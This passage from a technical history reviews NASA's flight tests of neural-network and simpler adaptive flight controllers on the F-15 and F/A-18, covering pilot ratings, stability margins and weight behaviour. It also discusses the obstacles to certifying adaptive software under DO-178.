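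| Left stabilator jammed at trim | Off | 8.5 g | 1.75 g | Over 150% |

Designers normally build an aircraft to withstand 150% of its design limit load without breaking, so either hardover could have destroyed the aircraft if the limiter had been off. For the canard case, the paper describes the feedback as reversed and halved, but the setting it gives corresponds to no feedback at all. This leaves some doubt about which failure the engineers simulated, but the limiter clearly had a large effect.

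Some conditions failed the 80% test partly because the scripted stick movements were unrealistic. The engineers reran these conditions with recordings of a pilot's inputs and approved them if the loads then stayed within the limit. This was reasonable because a pilot corrects for a damaged aircraft in ways a script cannot, although recorded inputs also cannot change in response to a new hardover. The team describes these reruns only for conditions that had failed, so they could remove false alarms but would not reveal a condition that had passed by luck.

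The limiter could be too sensitive. In a few simulations of the most severe canard and stabilator failures, it disengaged the network during the manoeuvre or within a few computer cycles of its start, usually because of the pitch limit. Using recorded pilot inputs solved this problem too, because the pilot had compensated for the aircraft's reduced stability. But these disengagements occurred in the failures where the network had the most to correct. Burken and Larson count 14 disengagements by the floating limiter, and Bosworth attributes the safety disengagements he observed to very aggressive flying.

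### Yaw weights that kept growing

The conference version of the paper by Larson and colleagues reproduces a test card from the piloted simulator. An engineering pilot flew the undamaged aircraft with the Generation 2a network engaged, at high and low aerodynamic pressure. The handling was good, and when the pilot disengaged the network, the sideways acceleration changed by at most 0.08 g and the yaw rate by at most 0.7 degrees per second.

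During both tests, however, four of the yaw weights and the network's yaw command grew continuously. The team accepted the result because the values stayed far below 1 and the effect on the aircraft was minor. The test criteria were acceptable handling and smooth disengagement, and the aircraft met both.

The result shows that a controller can pass such a test without its weights converging. The aircraft had no failure to correct, so the weights may have grown through drift or because the network was slowly learning an error in the aircraft model. It is unclear from the card which happened. A longer flight could have produced a larger command, though the limits on the weights and the very small range allowed for yaw commands would have contained it. To show that the learning itself was sound, the team would have needed either to require that the weights settle within a certain time or to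 explain why their continued growth was harmless.

### Clearance in the air

The team expanded the flight tests in stages: pilots first flew the research controller with learning off, then turned on the network in an undamaged aircraft, and then introduced failures, starting with the mildest. Before assessing the handling at each new condition, they tapped the controls sharply to check for vibration, flew turns and rolls to measure the loads, and disengaged the network mid-manoeuvre. In formation flights they kept further than usual from the other aircraft in case the network disengaged unexpectedly.

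Engineers in the control room watched the weights and compared the measured loads with the model's predictions, which they adjusted after flights. The loads in 2006 were mostly below 70% of the design limit but reached 84% on the ailerons. That difference is a good reason to keep a margin, although the aileron actuators were too weak to damage the aileron structure.

The team limited the stabilator jam to 4 degrees from trim, because a sudden return to the baseline aircraft from a larger jam would have been too violent. These failures existed only in software, so disengaging apparently gave the pilot back a fully working aircraft. That made the flights much safer, but it also means they did not test the fallback for a damaged aircraft, where the conventional controller takes over while the surface remains jammed.

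### What a redundant or civil system would still need

Together, the tests give good evidence that the flight computers could contain a sudden bad command in the conditions the team approved, but much less evidence that the network would learn the right correction. Smith, Barhorst and Urnes (2010), in *Design and Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight Control System*, also acknowledge that some verification and validation challenges remained.

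Containment was enough for a research aircraft that could fly without its neural network. In an aircraft that needed the network to stay in the air, an unnecessary disengagement or a single computer failure could be as dangerous as a hardover. Such an aircraft would need redundant network computers, and Burken and Larson note that adding even one computer would have changed the verification task.

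Comparing the outputs of two copies of the network could reveal a hardware fault, but not a design error that both copies shared. If both received the same misleading data, they could also learn the same wrong correction. If each copy used its own sensors, differences in noise could make the weights drift apart even if neither computer had a fault. Designers would have to decide how to synchronize the copies without letting a failed copy corrupt the other.

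A civil system would also need a way to recognise real damage and adjust the limiter, protection against slowly growing errors, and tests on failures that the designers had not used for tuning. Certifying its software would be a further obstacle. In a study for the FAA, Wilkinson and colleagues raised concerns about whether developers can feasibly apply DO-178B, the standard for airborne software, to adaptive systems. Bosworth listed adaptive control on redundant processors and the use of measured structural loads in the controller as future research for another NASA aircraft, an F/A-18.

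## What the F-15 flights showed, 2006 to 2009

Only flight tests could show whether the F-15's network would learn a useful correction, and NASA began them in early 2006. Two test pilots flew the aircraft with simulated failures, first with the network off and then with it on. According to Bomben and colleagues, the team aimed to improve the aircraft's handling under these failures by one full level on the standard scale.

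### The network and the two failures

In its full form, a sigma-pi network multiplies its inputs together in various combinations and adds up the weighted products. NASA's engineers left out the multiplication, which reduced the number of weights and made learning faster. The simplified network, which Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, describes in detail, was essentially a weighted sum. The pitch network had seven weights:

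| Weight | Input | Effect on the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The pitch command, including the baseline controller's error correction | Changes the overall gain |
| Proportional | Present pitch error | Changes the proportional gain |
| Integral | Accumulated pitch error | Changes the integral gain |
| Roll crossfeed | The roll command | Adds a pitch correction when the aircraft rolls |
| Yaw crossfeed | The yaw command | Adds a pitch correction when the aircraft yaws |
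| Bias | A constant | Retrims the aircraft |
| Angle of attack | Measured angle of attack | Adds a new feedback to the stabilators |

Each weight followed a learning rule like the one in the stability proof, including the L term that restrains the weights:

W' = −G(Zb + L|Z|W)

Here b is the input and Z is a learning signal calculated from the tracking error. The minus sign is needed because the controller subtracts the network's output from the command. Each input had its own dead zone, so one weight could change while another stayed fixed. Each weight also had upper and lower limits. If all the weights stopped changing, the network would become an ordinary linear controller, which engineers could analyse by conventional methods.

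For the first failure, the software froze the left stabilator at one of three positions: trim, 2 degrees from trim, or 4 degrees from trim. A pitch command then moved only the right stabilator, which produced half the expected pitching moment and a strong roll. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that moving the stick forward and back made the aircraft roll faster than it pitched. Once the aircraft had retrimmed, its response to small commands was practically the same for all three positions.

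The second failure made the aircraft less stable in pitch. The canards normally move with the angle of attack to offset the destabilising effect of their position ahead of the wing. The software multiplied this movement by a chosen number. At 1 the canards behaved normally, and at 0 they stayed still. At a negative value they moved the wrong way and pushed the nose up further when it rose.

### Pilot ratings with a frozen stabilator

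In the main test, the pilots flew in formation with an F-18 at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. They held their position beside it, moved up or down, and then returned as quickly as they could. Bomben and colleagues describe the target as a small ring around part of the F-18's canopy. To achieve the desired performance, a pilot had to keep a wingtip missile launcher lined up with that ring 75% of the time.

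The pilots rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. Ratings of 1 to 3 count as Level 1, 4 to 6 as Level 2, and 7 to 9 as Level 3. Both pilots gave the aircraft a 2 for holding position when it had no failure. Their ratings for the same task with the stabilator frozen were:

| Stabilator position | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
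|---|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Whether the network appears to have helped at trim depends on which of Pilot A's two flights without it is used as the baseline. On the first flight, Pilot A found the aircraft unpredictable in pitch and rated it 5. A fault in a control channel ended that flight before the network could be switched on. On a later date, Pilot A flew the same failure again without the network and rated it 3. The rating with the network on was also 3, which appears to be a full level better than on the first flight but is no better than on the later one.

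The most likely reason for the change is that the pilot had learned to fly the failed aircraft. Recordings show that the pilots unconsciously moved the stick diagonally to produce a pure pitching motion. Bomben and colleagues suggest running such tests with guest pilots, who would meet a severe failure without having practised on milder ones. The diagonal inputs may also have affected the network's learning, because they made pitch and roll rates rise and fall together.

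Bomben and colleagues also compared the ratings with standard methods for predicting handling, using flight data for the stabilator frozen at trim without the network. One method predicted Level 2 handling, in line with Pilot B's ratings, and another correctly predicted a tendency to oscillate. But a method that estimates the average pilot rating gave 8.4, while the pilots' formation ratings for that case ranged from 3 to 6, so an engineer relying on that estimate would have overestimated how much help the pilots needed.

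The network made the aircraft more responsive in pitch. With the stabilator 2 degrees from trim, Pilot A reported that the aircraft no longer felt sluggish and that the coupling between pitch and roll had gone. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes confirmed part of this from the network's recorded weights. The frequency at which the aircraft responded most strongly in pitch rose from about 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second, and the unwanted roll from a pitch command fell by about 30% near that frequency. Some coupling therefore remained, and some of the improvement Pilot A noticed may have come from practice.

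Results were no more consistent in a harder task, aiming a gunsight at an F-18 in a 3 g turn. With the stabilator frozen at trim, Pilot A's rating for moving onto the target improved from 5 to 3. Pilot B's rating for the same manoeuvre in pitch improved from 4 to 3, but the tendency to oscillate in pitch became much worse. Pilot B also changed the rating for holding the target several times during the task. Bomben and colleagues suggest that this was because the network was still learning, which changed the aircraft's handling while the pilot was trying to judge it.

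### Why the aircraft oscillated in roll

Pilot B's ratings of 7 reflect a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and make it larger. Pilots rate the tendency toward such oscillations on a separate scale from 1 to 6, where 4 means the oscillation does not grow and 5 means it grows under tight control. With the stabilator 2 degrees from trim, Pilot B gave a 2 without the network and a 5 in roll with it.

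Bosworth and Williams-Hayes looked for the cause by putting the weights from the end of each flight into a linear model of the aircraft. In Pilot B's two bad cases, the roll response dropped off sharply above 4 to 5 radians per second, unlike that of a normal aircraft. They changed one weight at a time and found that the roll crossfeed in the pitch network was mainly responsible. The crossfeed was meant to cancel the pitching that a roll command caused. But with the left stabilator frozen, any pitch correction also rolled the aircraft, so the crossfeed unintentionally changed the roll response.

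Setting the crossfeed to zero in the model made the roll response look more normal but brought back much of the unwanted pitching. Changing the command weight in the roll network from −0.15 to its limit of −0.50 worked better, restoring the desired roll response with no apparent drawback. In the case with the stabilator 4 degrees from trim, this weight had offset the crossfeed, and Pilot B had no oscillation.

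The roll weight had not adjusted in the other two cases because the roll errors stayed inside its dead zone, even while the aircraft was oscillating. The engineers had sized the dead zones for a healthy aircraft, and holding formation is mainly a pitch task. The pitch network went on learning a correction that disturbed roll, while the roll weight received no error to learn from. A smaller dead zone would have let the roll weight respond, but would also have made it more sensitive to noise and ordinary manoeuvres.

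This explanation fits the recorded weights well, but it comes from a model that held the weights constant. It also does not explain why Pilot A, who flew with the same failures, had no such trouble in formation. Pilot B may have flown more aggressively, and later said the tendency disappeared with gentler control.

NASA's published simulation study of the 2006 controller could not have revealed the pilot-induced oscillation problem. Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues simulated a stabilator frozen 4 degrees from trim and found that the network reduced the disturbance in vertical acceleration during a roll by about 40%. They used scripted stick movements, which allowed a fair comparison with the network on and off. But pilot-induced oscillations occur only when a pilot reacts to the aircraft, which a script doesn't do.

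### Stability margins with reversed canards

The canard tests of 2006 went down to a multiplier of −0.5. The aircraft proved more stable than the simulation had predicted, which left the network less to correct. NASA then changed the software to allow values down to −1.75. In the later flights, Bosworth measured these stability margins for the loop that controls the stabilators:

| Canard multiplier | Gain margin, network off | Gain margin, network on | Phase margin, network off | Phase margin, network on |
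|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | −5.3 dB | −6.3 dB | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | −3.1 dB | −6.5 dB | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | −2.5 dB | −4.6 dB | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | −1.7 dB | −5.0 dB | 17.4° | 46.3° |
| −1.75 | −0.6 dB | Not yet flown | 12.4° | Not yet flown |

These gain margins are negative because they measure how far the gain can fall before the aircraft becomes unstable, so a larger negative number is better. Most loops become unstable if their gain is too high, but an unstable aircraft also needs a minimum gain, because corrections that are too weak can't stabilize it. At a multiplier of −1.5 with the network off, the margin was −1.7 decibels, so an 18% drop in gain would have made the aircraft unstable. With the network on, the margin was −5.0 decibels, so the gain could fall by 44%.

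The phase margin at −1.5 rose from 17.4 to 46.3 degrees, just above the 45 degrees that the US military specification typically requires. The extra delay that the loop could tolerate is the phase margin divided by the frequency at which Bosworth measured it. At −1.5 this rose by only a third, from about 0.15 to 0.21 seconds. At the two mildest settings it fell, from 0.24 seconds to 0.21 at −0.5 and to 0.20 at −1.0, because the network had raised the gain and the loop was working faster. The network was thus most useful for severe failures and reduced the tolerance for delay in mild ones.

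The pilots' ratings at −0.5 broadly agree. In formation flight, Pilot A's rating for holding position improved from 3 to 2 with the network on, and the tendency to oscillate disappeared. Pilot B also found holding position easier, but thought moving into position had become slightly worse.

### How NASA calculated the margins

Engineers normally measure a margin directly by adding a programmed signal to the command for the control surface and recording how it travels around the loop. The F-15 could not add such a signal, so the pilot moved the stick back and forth at a steadily rising frequency, a manoeuvre called a frequency sweep. But the controller also sends the pilot's command forward through its reference model, so engineers could not determine the loop's behaviour from the stick movements alone.

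Bosworth therefore divided the problem in two. The flight data showed how the aircraft, including its altered canards, responded to the stabilators. He calculated the controller's response from a mathematical model, then combined the two responses to describe the whole loop. This division was sensible because he measured the more uncertain part, the aircraft, in flight. To check the method, he used it to calculate the aircraft's response to the stick, and the result closely matched his direct measurement.

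The margin calculation needed constant gains, but the network's weights changed during the sweep. Bosworth therefore fixed each weight at its average over the manoeuvre, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. If a weight moved steadily from 0 to −0.4 during a sweep, the calculation would use −0.2, which was correct only for a moment, and the margin at the end could be quite different from the calculated one.

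Repeating the calculation with weights from different moments gave responses on either side of the measured one, so the average was a reasonable approximation. But freezing the weights leaves out the learning, and learning can reduce a loop's tolerance of delay. The margins in the table therefore describe the controller as the network had adjusted it by then, without the effect of further adjustment.

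### Weights that did not settle

Before each sweep, the pilot flew the same series of manoeuvres, from sharp taps on the controls to full rolls and turns at 3 and 4 g. This gave the network consistent inputs and let Bosworth see how each weight responded. The proportional weight behaved best, since it changed more for larger failures and its adjustments became smaller during the series. The integral and angle-of-attack weights showed signs of settling after mild failures but not clearly after severe ones.

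The sweep at the end caused a large change. No aircraft can keep up with very fast stick movements, so the error grows for reasons unrelated to the failure. The network cannot distinguish this error from one caused by damage, so it learns from both. Sweeps this fast do not occur in normal flight, but Bosworth thought gusts, a sudden manoeuvre to avoid a collision, or a pilot's abrupt reaction to a failure might have a similar effect.

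At a multiplier of −1.5, the pilot repeated the sweep without resetting the network. The weights kept changing during the second sweep, so they had not converged, and the command weight reached its limit of −0.5. Since the controller subtracts the network's output, a value of −0.5 increases the command by half. The overall gain continued to rise, which reduced the margin against excessive gain at high frequencies. After the second sweep the aircraft followed its reference model more closely, but a peak had begun to appear in its response at about 15 radians per second (2.4 cycles per second). More gain could eventually have caused the airframe to vibrate in bending.

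All of this is consistent with the stability proof, which establishes boundedness but not convergence. In this case, however, the command weight stopped because it reached a limit an engineer had chosen.

### Following the model at the expense of margin

The second sweep reduced the tracking error but also reduced the stability margin. The learning rule uses the tracking error, which higher gain usually reduces. No sensor on the aircraft measured the stability margin, and no term in the rule represented it. The failure had lowered the gain, so raising it again improved both at first. Past a certain point, raising it further improved tracking but reduced the margin, and the learning rule could not detect that point.

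Bosworth expected the network to respond once the margin was so small that the aircraft began to oscillate, since an oscillation produces an error, but the response could have been in the wrong direction. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, traced the growth of the gain to one of the network's inputs, the error correction from the baseline controller. This input and the learning signal both came from the tracking error e. If the input is 2e and the learning signal is 3e, their product is 6e², which is positive whether the error is positive or negative. An oscillating error that averages zero therefore still pushes the weight steadily towards higher gain.

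Delay made the problem worse. The network's commands took four or five computer cycles (50 to 63 milliseconds) to pass between the network and the flight computers, so every quick movement of the stick produced some error that no value of the weight could remove. The weight grew, the aircraft started to oscillate, and the oscillation made the weight grow faster. Burken and colleagues report that this could continue after the pilot had stopped moving the stick.

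Bosworth suggested two remedies. The controller could relax its reference model when the aircraft could no longer follow it safely, or engineers could add a measurement of stability margin to the learning rule. The original goal was also demanding, because the response had to stay within a band around the reference model so narrow that pilots would not notice the difference. The network never fully achieved this in the canard tests.

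### The revised controllers of 2008

In the slides of Bosworth (2009), in *Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control Project*, NASA's improved controllers, Generation 2a and 2b, date from 2008. Burken and colleagues describe five changes in Generation 2a:

1. The network no longer received the baseline controller's error correction as an input. It received the reference model's commands and measured motions such as pitch rate, which broke the direct link between input and learning signal.
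2. Each axis had one dead zone instead of one for every input, so all its weights started and stopped learning together. For roll, the dead zone was 2 degrees per second.
3. The yaw network learned from the error in the aircraft's sideslip angle instead of from the rudder command.
4. The learning gain fell automatically during aggressive manoeuvres.
5. Every weight decayed slightly towards zero in each cycle.

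The fourth change limits the effective learning gain. In the one-state example of the stability proof, this gain was Gb², so it rose steeply in violent manoeuvres. The revised rule replaces G with G/(1 + Rb²), where R is a constant. The effective gain is then Gb²/(1 + Rb²), which stays below G/R however violent the manoeuvre.

Decay removes weights that no longer reduce the error, including some that may be needed again later. If each weight kept 99.9% of its value in every cycle, for example, it would lose half its value in about nine seconds without further learning. A correction learned during a turn could fade in the level flight that followed, and the network would have to learn it again.

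The flights compared the controllers in rolls from one bank angle to another, with the left stabilator frozen at trim. The error in roll rate reached about 14 degrees per second without a network and was about the same or worse with the 2006 network. It peaked at 7 degrees per second with Generation 2a. The pilots' average rating for holding position in formation was 4 without a network, 5 with the 2006 network and 3 with Generation 2a.

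The halved error is a stronger result than the pilot ratings. Burken and colleagues acknowledge that they needed more ratings to be certain, and the averages don't show how few there were. The 2006 ratings without the network were 5, 3 and 4, which average 4. The 5 for the old network is the average of Pilot A's 3 and Pilot B's 7 in roll, so it represents neither pilot's experience. Some of the difference in error may also have come from how the pilots flew, because they cannot repeat their stick movements exactly.

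The simulation predicted the revised controller's behavior with a frozen stabilator better than it had predicted the canard failure. When Larson and colleagues fed it pilot inputs recorded during a flight, the simulated aircraft's motions and the network's roll and pitch commands closely matched those from the flight. The network's yaw command matched less well, but it was very small. This supports using the simulator to study similar failures, though a match on one flight is limited evidence for failures that nobody has flown.

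NASA retired the F-15 after a final display flight on 30 January 2009.

### What the flights left open

The flights did not establish what would happen during long manoeuvring. Burken and colleagues removed the most likely cause of the steadily rising gain, but they report no stability margins for Generation 2a, only tracking errors and ratings, and no test of whether its weights settled. In the ground test of that controller, four yaw weights kept growing. A cautious engineer would therefore assume that any weight might reach its limit and check the margins there. Each weight has two limits, so the seven original pitch weights give 128 combinations to check at every flight condition, which is feasible, but all 23 weights give more than eight million.

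A larger gap is that the flights did not involve real damage. NASA chose failures that the aircraft could fly with safely, and produced them in software. Software can reproduce a jammed control surface fairly realistically, but losing part of a wing also changes the aircraft's weight, balance and drag, may damage sensors, and can alter the frequencies at which the structure vibrates. The baseline controller also coped with every failure the pilots flew. Even with the canard multiplier at −1.75, the aircraft remained barely stable with the network off. The flights therefore show that a network can improve the handling of a flyable aircraft, but they did not test whether it could save one that the baseline controller could not fly.

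There is also little evidence about failures outside the programmed set. The engineers had tuned the 2006 network on the same two kinds of failure that were later tested in flight. In the 2006 flights, the pilots used the network with failures at only one speed and altitude, and only the left stabilator froze. The published results treat loss of stability and loss of control power separately, although a damaged tail could cause both at once.

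## Simpler adaptive controllers on the F/A-18 and the certification question, 2009 to 2016

In April 2009, three months after the F-15's last flight, NASA asked industry, universities and other agencies for ideas for its next adaptive control experiment. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues report in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers* that the replies led NASA to try simple adaptive controllers, because these should be easier to verify than the F-15's network of 23 weights. NASA also wanted to study how pilots and adaptive controllers affect each other. It tested the new controllers on an F/A-18 fighter and counts ten research flights, completed in 2011.

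### Why NASA wanted fewer parameters

Hanson and colleagues assumed that a simpler controller would cost less to build and verify, and that manufacturers and certification authorities would accept it more readily. They looked for complexity in a controller's settings, calculations and inputs. Every learning rate, gain and filter setting needs tuning and may interact with the others. Every integrator needs a starting value and limits, and every division needs protection against dividing by zero. Every input needs an analysis of its noise, its delay and what happens if it fails.

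A controller with two learned parameters has only 4 combinations of limits to check for stability, and one with four has 16, compared with more than eight million for the F-15's network.

The F/A-18's baseline controller used dynamic inversion. Miller reports in *Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Baseline Control Law* that it generally handled well and that the flight results agreed with simulation, though the pilots noted some deficiencies. The adaptive part was a separate mode that the pilot could select, and it acted only in pitch and roll.

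The team tuned the controllers for a single condition, 240 knots at 25,000 feet. At that speed and altitude, no combination of control-surface movements could exceed the aircraft's structural limits, and the pilot had room to recover from a loss of control. Choosing this condition dealt with the danger of a hardover more simply than the F-15's floating limiter had, but the results apply to only one part of the flight envelope.

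### The learning rule

NASA flew three versions of the controller, sMRAC, onMRAC and onMRAC+, called here the simple, intermediate and full versions. MRAC stands for model reference adaptive control. Like the F-15's network, all three learn from the error against a reference model.

In roll, the simple version has one learned parameter, θ:

command = baseline command + θp

θ' = Gep

Here p is the roll rate, e is the reference model's roll rate minus the actual one, and G is the learning gain. If the aircraft rolls to the right faster than it should, p is positive and e is negative, so θ falls and the added command opposes the roll, which in effect adds damping. The pitch axis works in almost the same way, with pitch rate in place of roll rate.

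In piloted simulations, this rule coped very well with a change in damping, which one parameter can cancel exactly. It did badly when the pilot gave rapid commands or when the failure had a different form. No value of θ could then remove all the error, so θ kept changing until the control surfaces could not move fast enough and the aircraft became unstable.

The intermediate version adds two safeguards:

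θ' = G(ep − νp²θ) / (1 + Np²)

The denominator is the normalisation from the F-15's revised controller, which slows learning during violent manoeuvres. The term with ν is the optimal control modification. It pulls θ back towards zero, and pulls harder when the aircraft is rolling fast. (This is a simplified form without the constant factors. In the equation that Hanson and colleagues print, the term has the opposite sign unless ν is negative, which is probably a misprint, since they describe its effect as damping.)

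In *Robust Adaptive Optimal Control Modification with Large Adaptive Gain*, Nguyen and Ishihara derived the modification by treating learning as an optimal control problem. They aimed to allow fast learning without fast oscillations. In the one-state example from the stability proofs, with a learning gain of 100, adding the modification with ν = 0.1 makes the oscillation fade in about half a second instead of three and raises the tolerable delay from 0.02 to 0.11 seconds. It also leaves a lasting error of about 0.08, which the unmodified rule would have removed, so a designer choosing ν has to trade accuracy for stability.

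The full version adds a second learned parameter, σ, to each axis:

command = baseline command + θp + σ

σ follows the error directly and does not depend on roll rate, so it can correct disturbances that damping cannot, such as a pitching motion caused by a roll command. In pitch, the team left the optimal control modification off σ to find out whether normalisation alone would keep it steady.

### Failures and pilot ratings

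NASA simulated two failures by altering the aerodynamic tables inside the baseline controller. One reduced pitch damping by 80%, and the other reduced roll damping by 117%, so that a roll tended to speed up instead of slowing down. Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues describe two more in *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*. In one, moving the stick sideways also made the aircraft pitch, and in the other, the left stabilator froze at zero degrees, slightly away from trim.

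For the pitch damping failure, pilots tracked another aircraft in a 2 g turn. For the other three failures, they flew two aircraft lengths behind a target, moved a mark on their display onto its wingtip and held it there. The team tested the coupling and stabilator failures with the controllers in random order, which reduces the practice effect that had complicated the F-15 ratings.

| Simulated failure | Simple version | Intermediate version | Full version |
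|---|---|---|---|
| None | Level 1 | Level 1 | Rated 5 for moving onto the target |
| Pitch damping reduced by 80% | Better for moving onto the target | Better for moving onto the target, but unwanted pitching remained | Better for moving onto the target, but unpredictable |
| Roll damping reduced by 117% | Better for moving onto the target | Severe oscillation on one attempt | Level 1 restored for holding the target |
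| Sideways stick also causes pitch | About 25% of the coupling removed | Ratings the same or better | About 50% of the coupling removed |
| Left stabilator frozen | One pilot's rating improved | That improvement disappeared | Less tracking error, but no better ratings than the baseline |

No version of the controller was best in all conditions. With the coupling failure, all three pilots gave the full version the same ratings for holding the target as they had given the baseline controller without a failure. But the full version made the undamaged aircraft harder to fly, which violated the team's "do no harm" requirement. Hanson and colleagues found no significant side effects in the simple version, though it helped less. Each result comes from only one to three pilots.

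Tracking error did not reliably predict the pilots' ratings. With reduced pitch damping, the intermediate version brought Pilot A's tracking error back to about the level of the undamaged aircraft, but the pilot rated it 5, worse than the 2 given to the baseline controller without a failure. In one roll task, the adaptive controller with the worst rating had the lowest tracking error, because the pilot had flown more gently. An acceptance test based only on tracking error would have missed both problems.

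### Two kinds of oscillation

The worst event occurred with the intermediate version and the roll damping failure. Pilot A was flying close behind the target, whose wingtip vortex pushed on one wing and caused a steady roll error. θ was at the right value to cancel the failure. It then drifted to zero, which brought the failure back, and about two seconds later it reached its original magnitude with the opposite sign, which doubled the failure's effect. The pilot and aircraft went into a severe roll oscillation. Pilot A repeated the task, and the published rating comes from the second attempt.

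The drift comes from the learning rule, θ' = Gep. Because p is the roll rate, the rate at which the bank angle changes, a constant error e makes θ change by Ge times the change in bank angle. Leaving aside the two safeguards, θ therefore follows the bank angle, which is unrelated to the lost damping. Normalisation made the changes more abrupt because it allowed fast learning mainly when the roll rate was near zero. A milder form of the same problem appeared in the 2 g turn, where Pilot A's habit of using stick and rudder against each other also produced a steady roll error.

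Hanson and colleagues propose removing steady signals from the roll inputs with a high-pass filter, which had worked in pitch. The full version did not oscillate this way in the formation task, probably because σ absorbed the steady error.

In pitch, σ caused a different problem. It responded to errors caused by the pilot's abrupt commands and changed the command while the pilot was still making it. Pilot A reported overshoots in the undamaged aircraft and had to stop correcting for a moment to "let everything kind of die out". Normalisation alone was evidently not enough, but adding the optimal control modification to σ looked promising in simulation.

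The F-15's network had also learned from errors unrelated to the aircraft's failures. Having fewer parameters did not prevent this, but it made the cause easier to find, because the team could compare a recorded θ with the value that would have cancelled the failure. No one could do that for a network with many equally good sets of weights.

### What the flights imply for neural networks

These controllers had almost nothing in common with a neural network except the learning rule. They multiplied a measured rate by one number and, in the full version, added a second number to the result. They had no layers, nonlinear functions or combinations of inputs. The F/A-18 flights therefore provide evidence about adaptive control, but very little about whether a neural network can be verified.

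The F/A-18 results weaken the case for using a neural network. NASA concluded that the F/A-18 controllers improved performance and handling about as much as the F-15's network had, with far less complexity. The comparison is loose, because the aircraft, baseline controllers and most of the failures differed. Even so, someone proposing a network for a similar task should now have to show what its extra weights achieve.

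The choice of failures favoured the simple controllers. θ can cancel the error caused by a change in damping, whereas a network should have an advantage when the error depends on the aircraft's state in a complicated way. The coupling failure produced a slightly more complicated error, and the two extra parameters of the full version helped there. NASA did not flight-test a failure complicated enough to need a network.

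### The gaps that Jacklin listed

DO-178 is the civil aviation standard for airborne software. It sets objectives for planning, requirements, design, code and testing, which are more demanding when the consequences of failure are more serious. The FAA accepts compliance with the standard as one way to obtain approval. Version C followed version B in 2011 and added supplements on model-based development and formal (mathematical) methods.

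In 2008, Jacklin divided the guidance in DO-178B into 25 items and judged 6 of them harder to satisfy for adaptive software. They were the performance requirements, the software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the certification plan and the records of development. The other 19, including coding standards and configuration control, were no harder than usual.

The first difficulty in setting requirements is deciding what the controller is for. Jacklin asks whether it should always be active or only when the pilot turns it on. A controller that the pilot turns on might be approved as a pilot's aid, which is a less demanding category. Jacklin's example is a light-aircraft autopilot with a button that levels the wings, even from 75 degrees of roll. The pilot-selected mode on the F/A-18 would fit this approach, though a pilot whose aircraft has just been damaged may have little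 time to select it.

A requirement for learning would also have to state what the controller must learn, how accurately and how soon. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, noted that no analytical or formal method could guarantee convergence to the best values within a given time. One partial solution is to test the learning rule separately on an invented aircraft model with a single known answer, though this would show only that the rule works in ideal conditions.

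Engineers also had no accepted measure of how close a learning controller is to instability. Jacklin suggests building on a method developed for the X-38, an experimental spacecraft, in which small test signals to the control surfaces let engineers calculate stability margins in flight. But test signals can change what the controller learns, so Schaefer and colleagues avoided frequency sweeps and measured the coupling during the pilots' normal tasks instead.

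The lack of a margin measure may be more of an engineering obstacle than a legal one. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the American rules for large aircraft do not mention gain or phase margins. The rules require behaviour that a flight test can demonstrate, such as heavy damping of short pitch oscillations. A learning controller could pass such a test, but engineers would still need a margin measure for learned values that did not occur during it.

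Developing a controller by trial and error also makes certification harder. Jacklin, citing work with Nguyen from 2007, writes that engineers had to find acceptable learning gains by trial and error in simulation. But under DO-178B, developers are expected to write their test plans and pass criteria before the code. Engineers who adjust a controller until it works also tend not to record what failed, and those records are part of the evidence for certification. The F/A-18 team also tuned its controllers in a piloted simulator, aiming for the fastest learning without side effects.

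Jacklin doubts that certification officials would rely on a Lyapunov proof, even a sound one, that most engineers do not understand. Developers who relied on simulation instead would have to show that the simulator was accurate enough, and they had no common aircraft model for comparing controllers.

Jacklin sees two options when nobody can show that a controller is reliable in every condition. Developers can narrow what the controller has to do, as NASA did on the F/A-18, or monitor it during operation. NASA tried monitoring on the F-15 with the program that calculates error bars for a network. Jacklin's 2006 slides show high confidence and small control errors with the left stabilator frozen 2 degrees from trim. This result is encouraging, but it did not test the monitor's main purpose, which is to warn when learning goes wrong.

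### The 2016 study for the FAA

In 2016, Wilkinson and colleagues published an FAA-sponsored study by NASA's Langley centre and the avionics company Honeywell. The study works through the objectives of DO-178 for an example flight controller that estimates the aircraft's changing properties on board. The controller uses its updated parameters only when triggered, for example by a pilot's command or a system that detects damage. Otherwise it behaves like a fixed controller.

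The team chose an example that it thought engineers could analyse, so the results apply to a fairly favourable case. The team required the parameters to stay within ranges that guarantee stability, and the control error to converge to nearly zero. It excluded programs that rewrite themselves or evolve by random mutation, because they are extremely hard to model.

| DO-178 objective | Result for the example controller | Evidence the study proposes |
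|---|---|---|
| Produce the final program and install it | No harder | Usual methods |
| Follow design and coding standards | Probably no harder | Usual methods |
| Show that requirements, design and code agree | Harder, because reviewers must follow stability and convergence through every level | Formal methods |
| Find the greatest use of memory and processing time | Harder, because use may depend on what the controller has learned | Analysis, set limits and runtime monitors |
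| Write tests with correct expected results | Harder, because the right output depends on the learned values | Formal methods to generate tests and results |
| Show that the tests cover the requirements | Changes meaning, because testing alone cannot cover all the behaviour | Combined coverage by testing, analysis and simulation |
| Show that the tests cover the code | Not sufficient, because it does not measure coverage of the learned values | No adequate method yet |

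Wilkinson and colleagues ran out of resources before finishing the table, and they hedge several entries. They argue more firmly for their general conclusion that certification of an adaptive system probably cannot rest mainly on testing and will need much more mathematical analysis.

### One objective followed through

The last row of the table shows where the standard stops working. For the most critical software, tests must show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself, so that they expose missing requirements and code that no requirement calls for.

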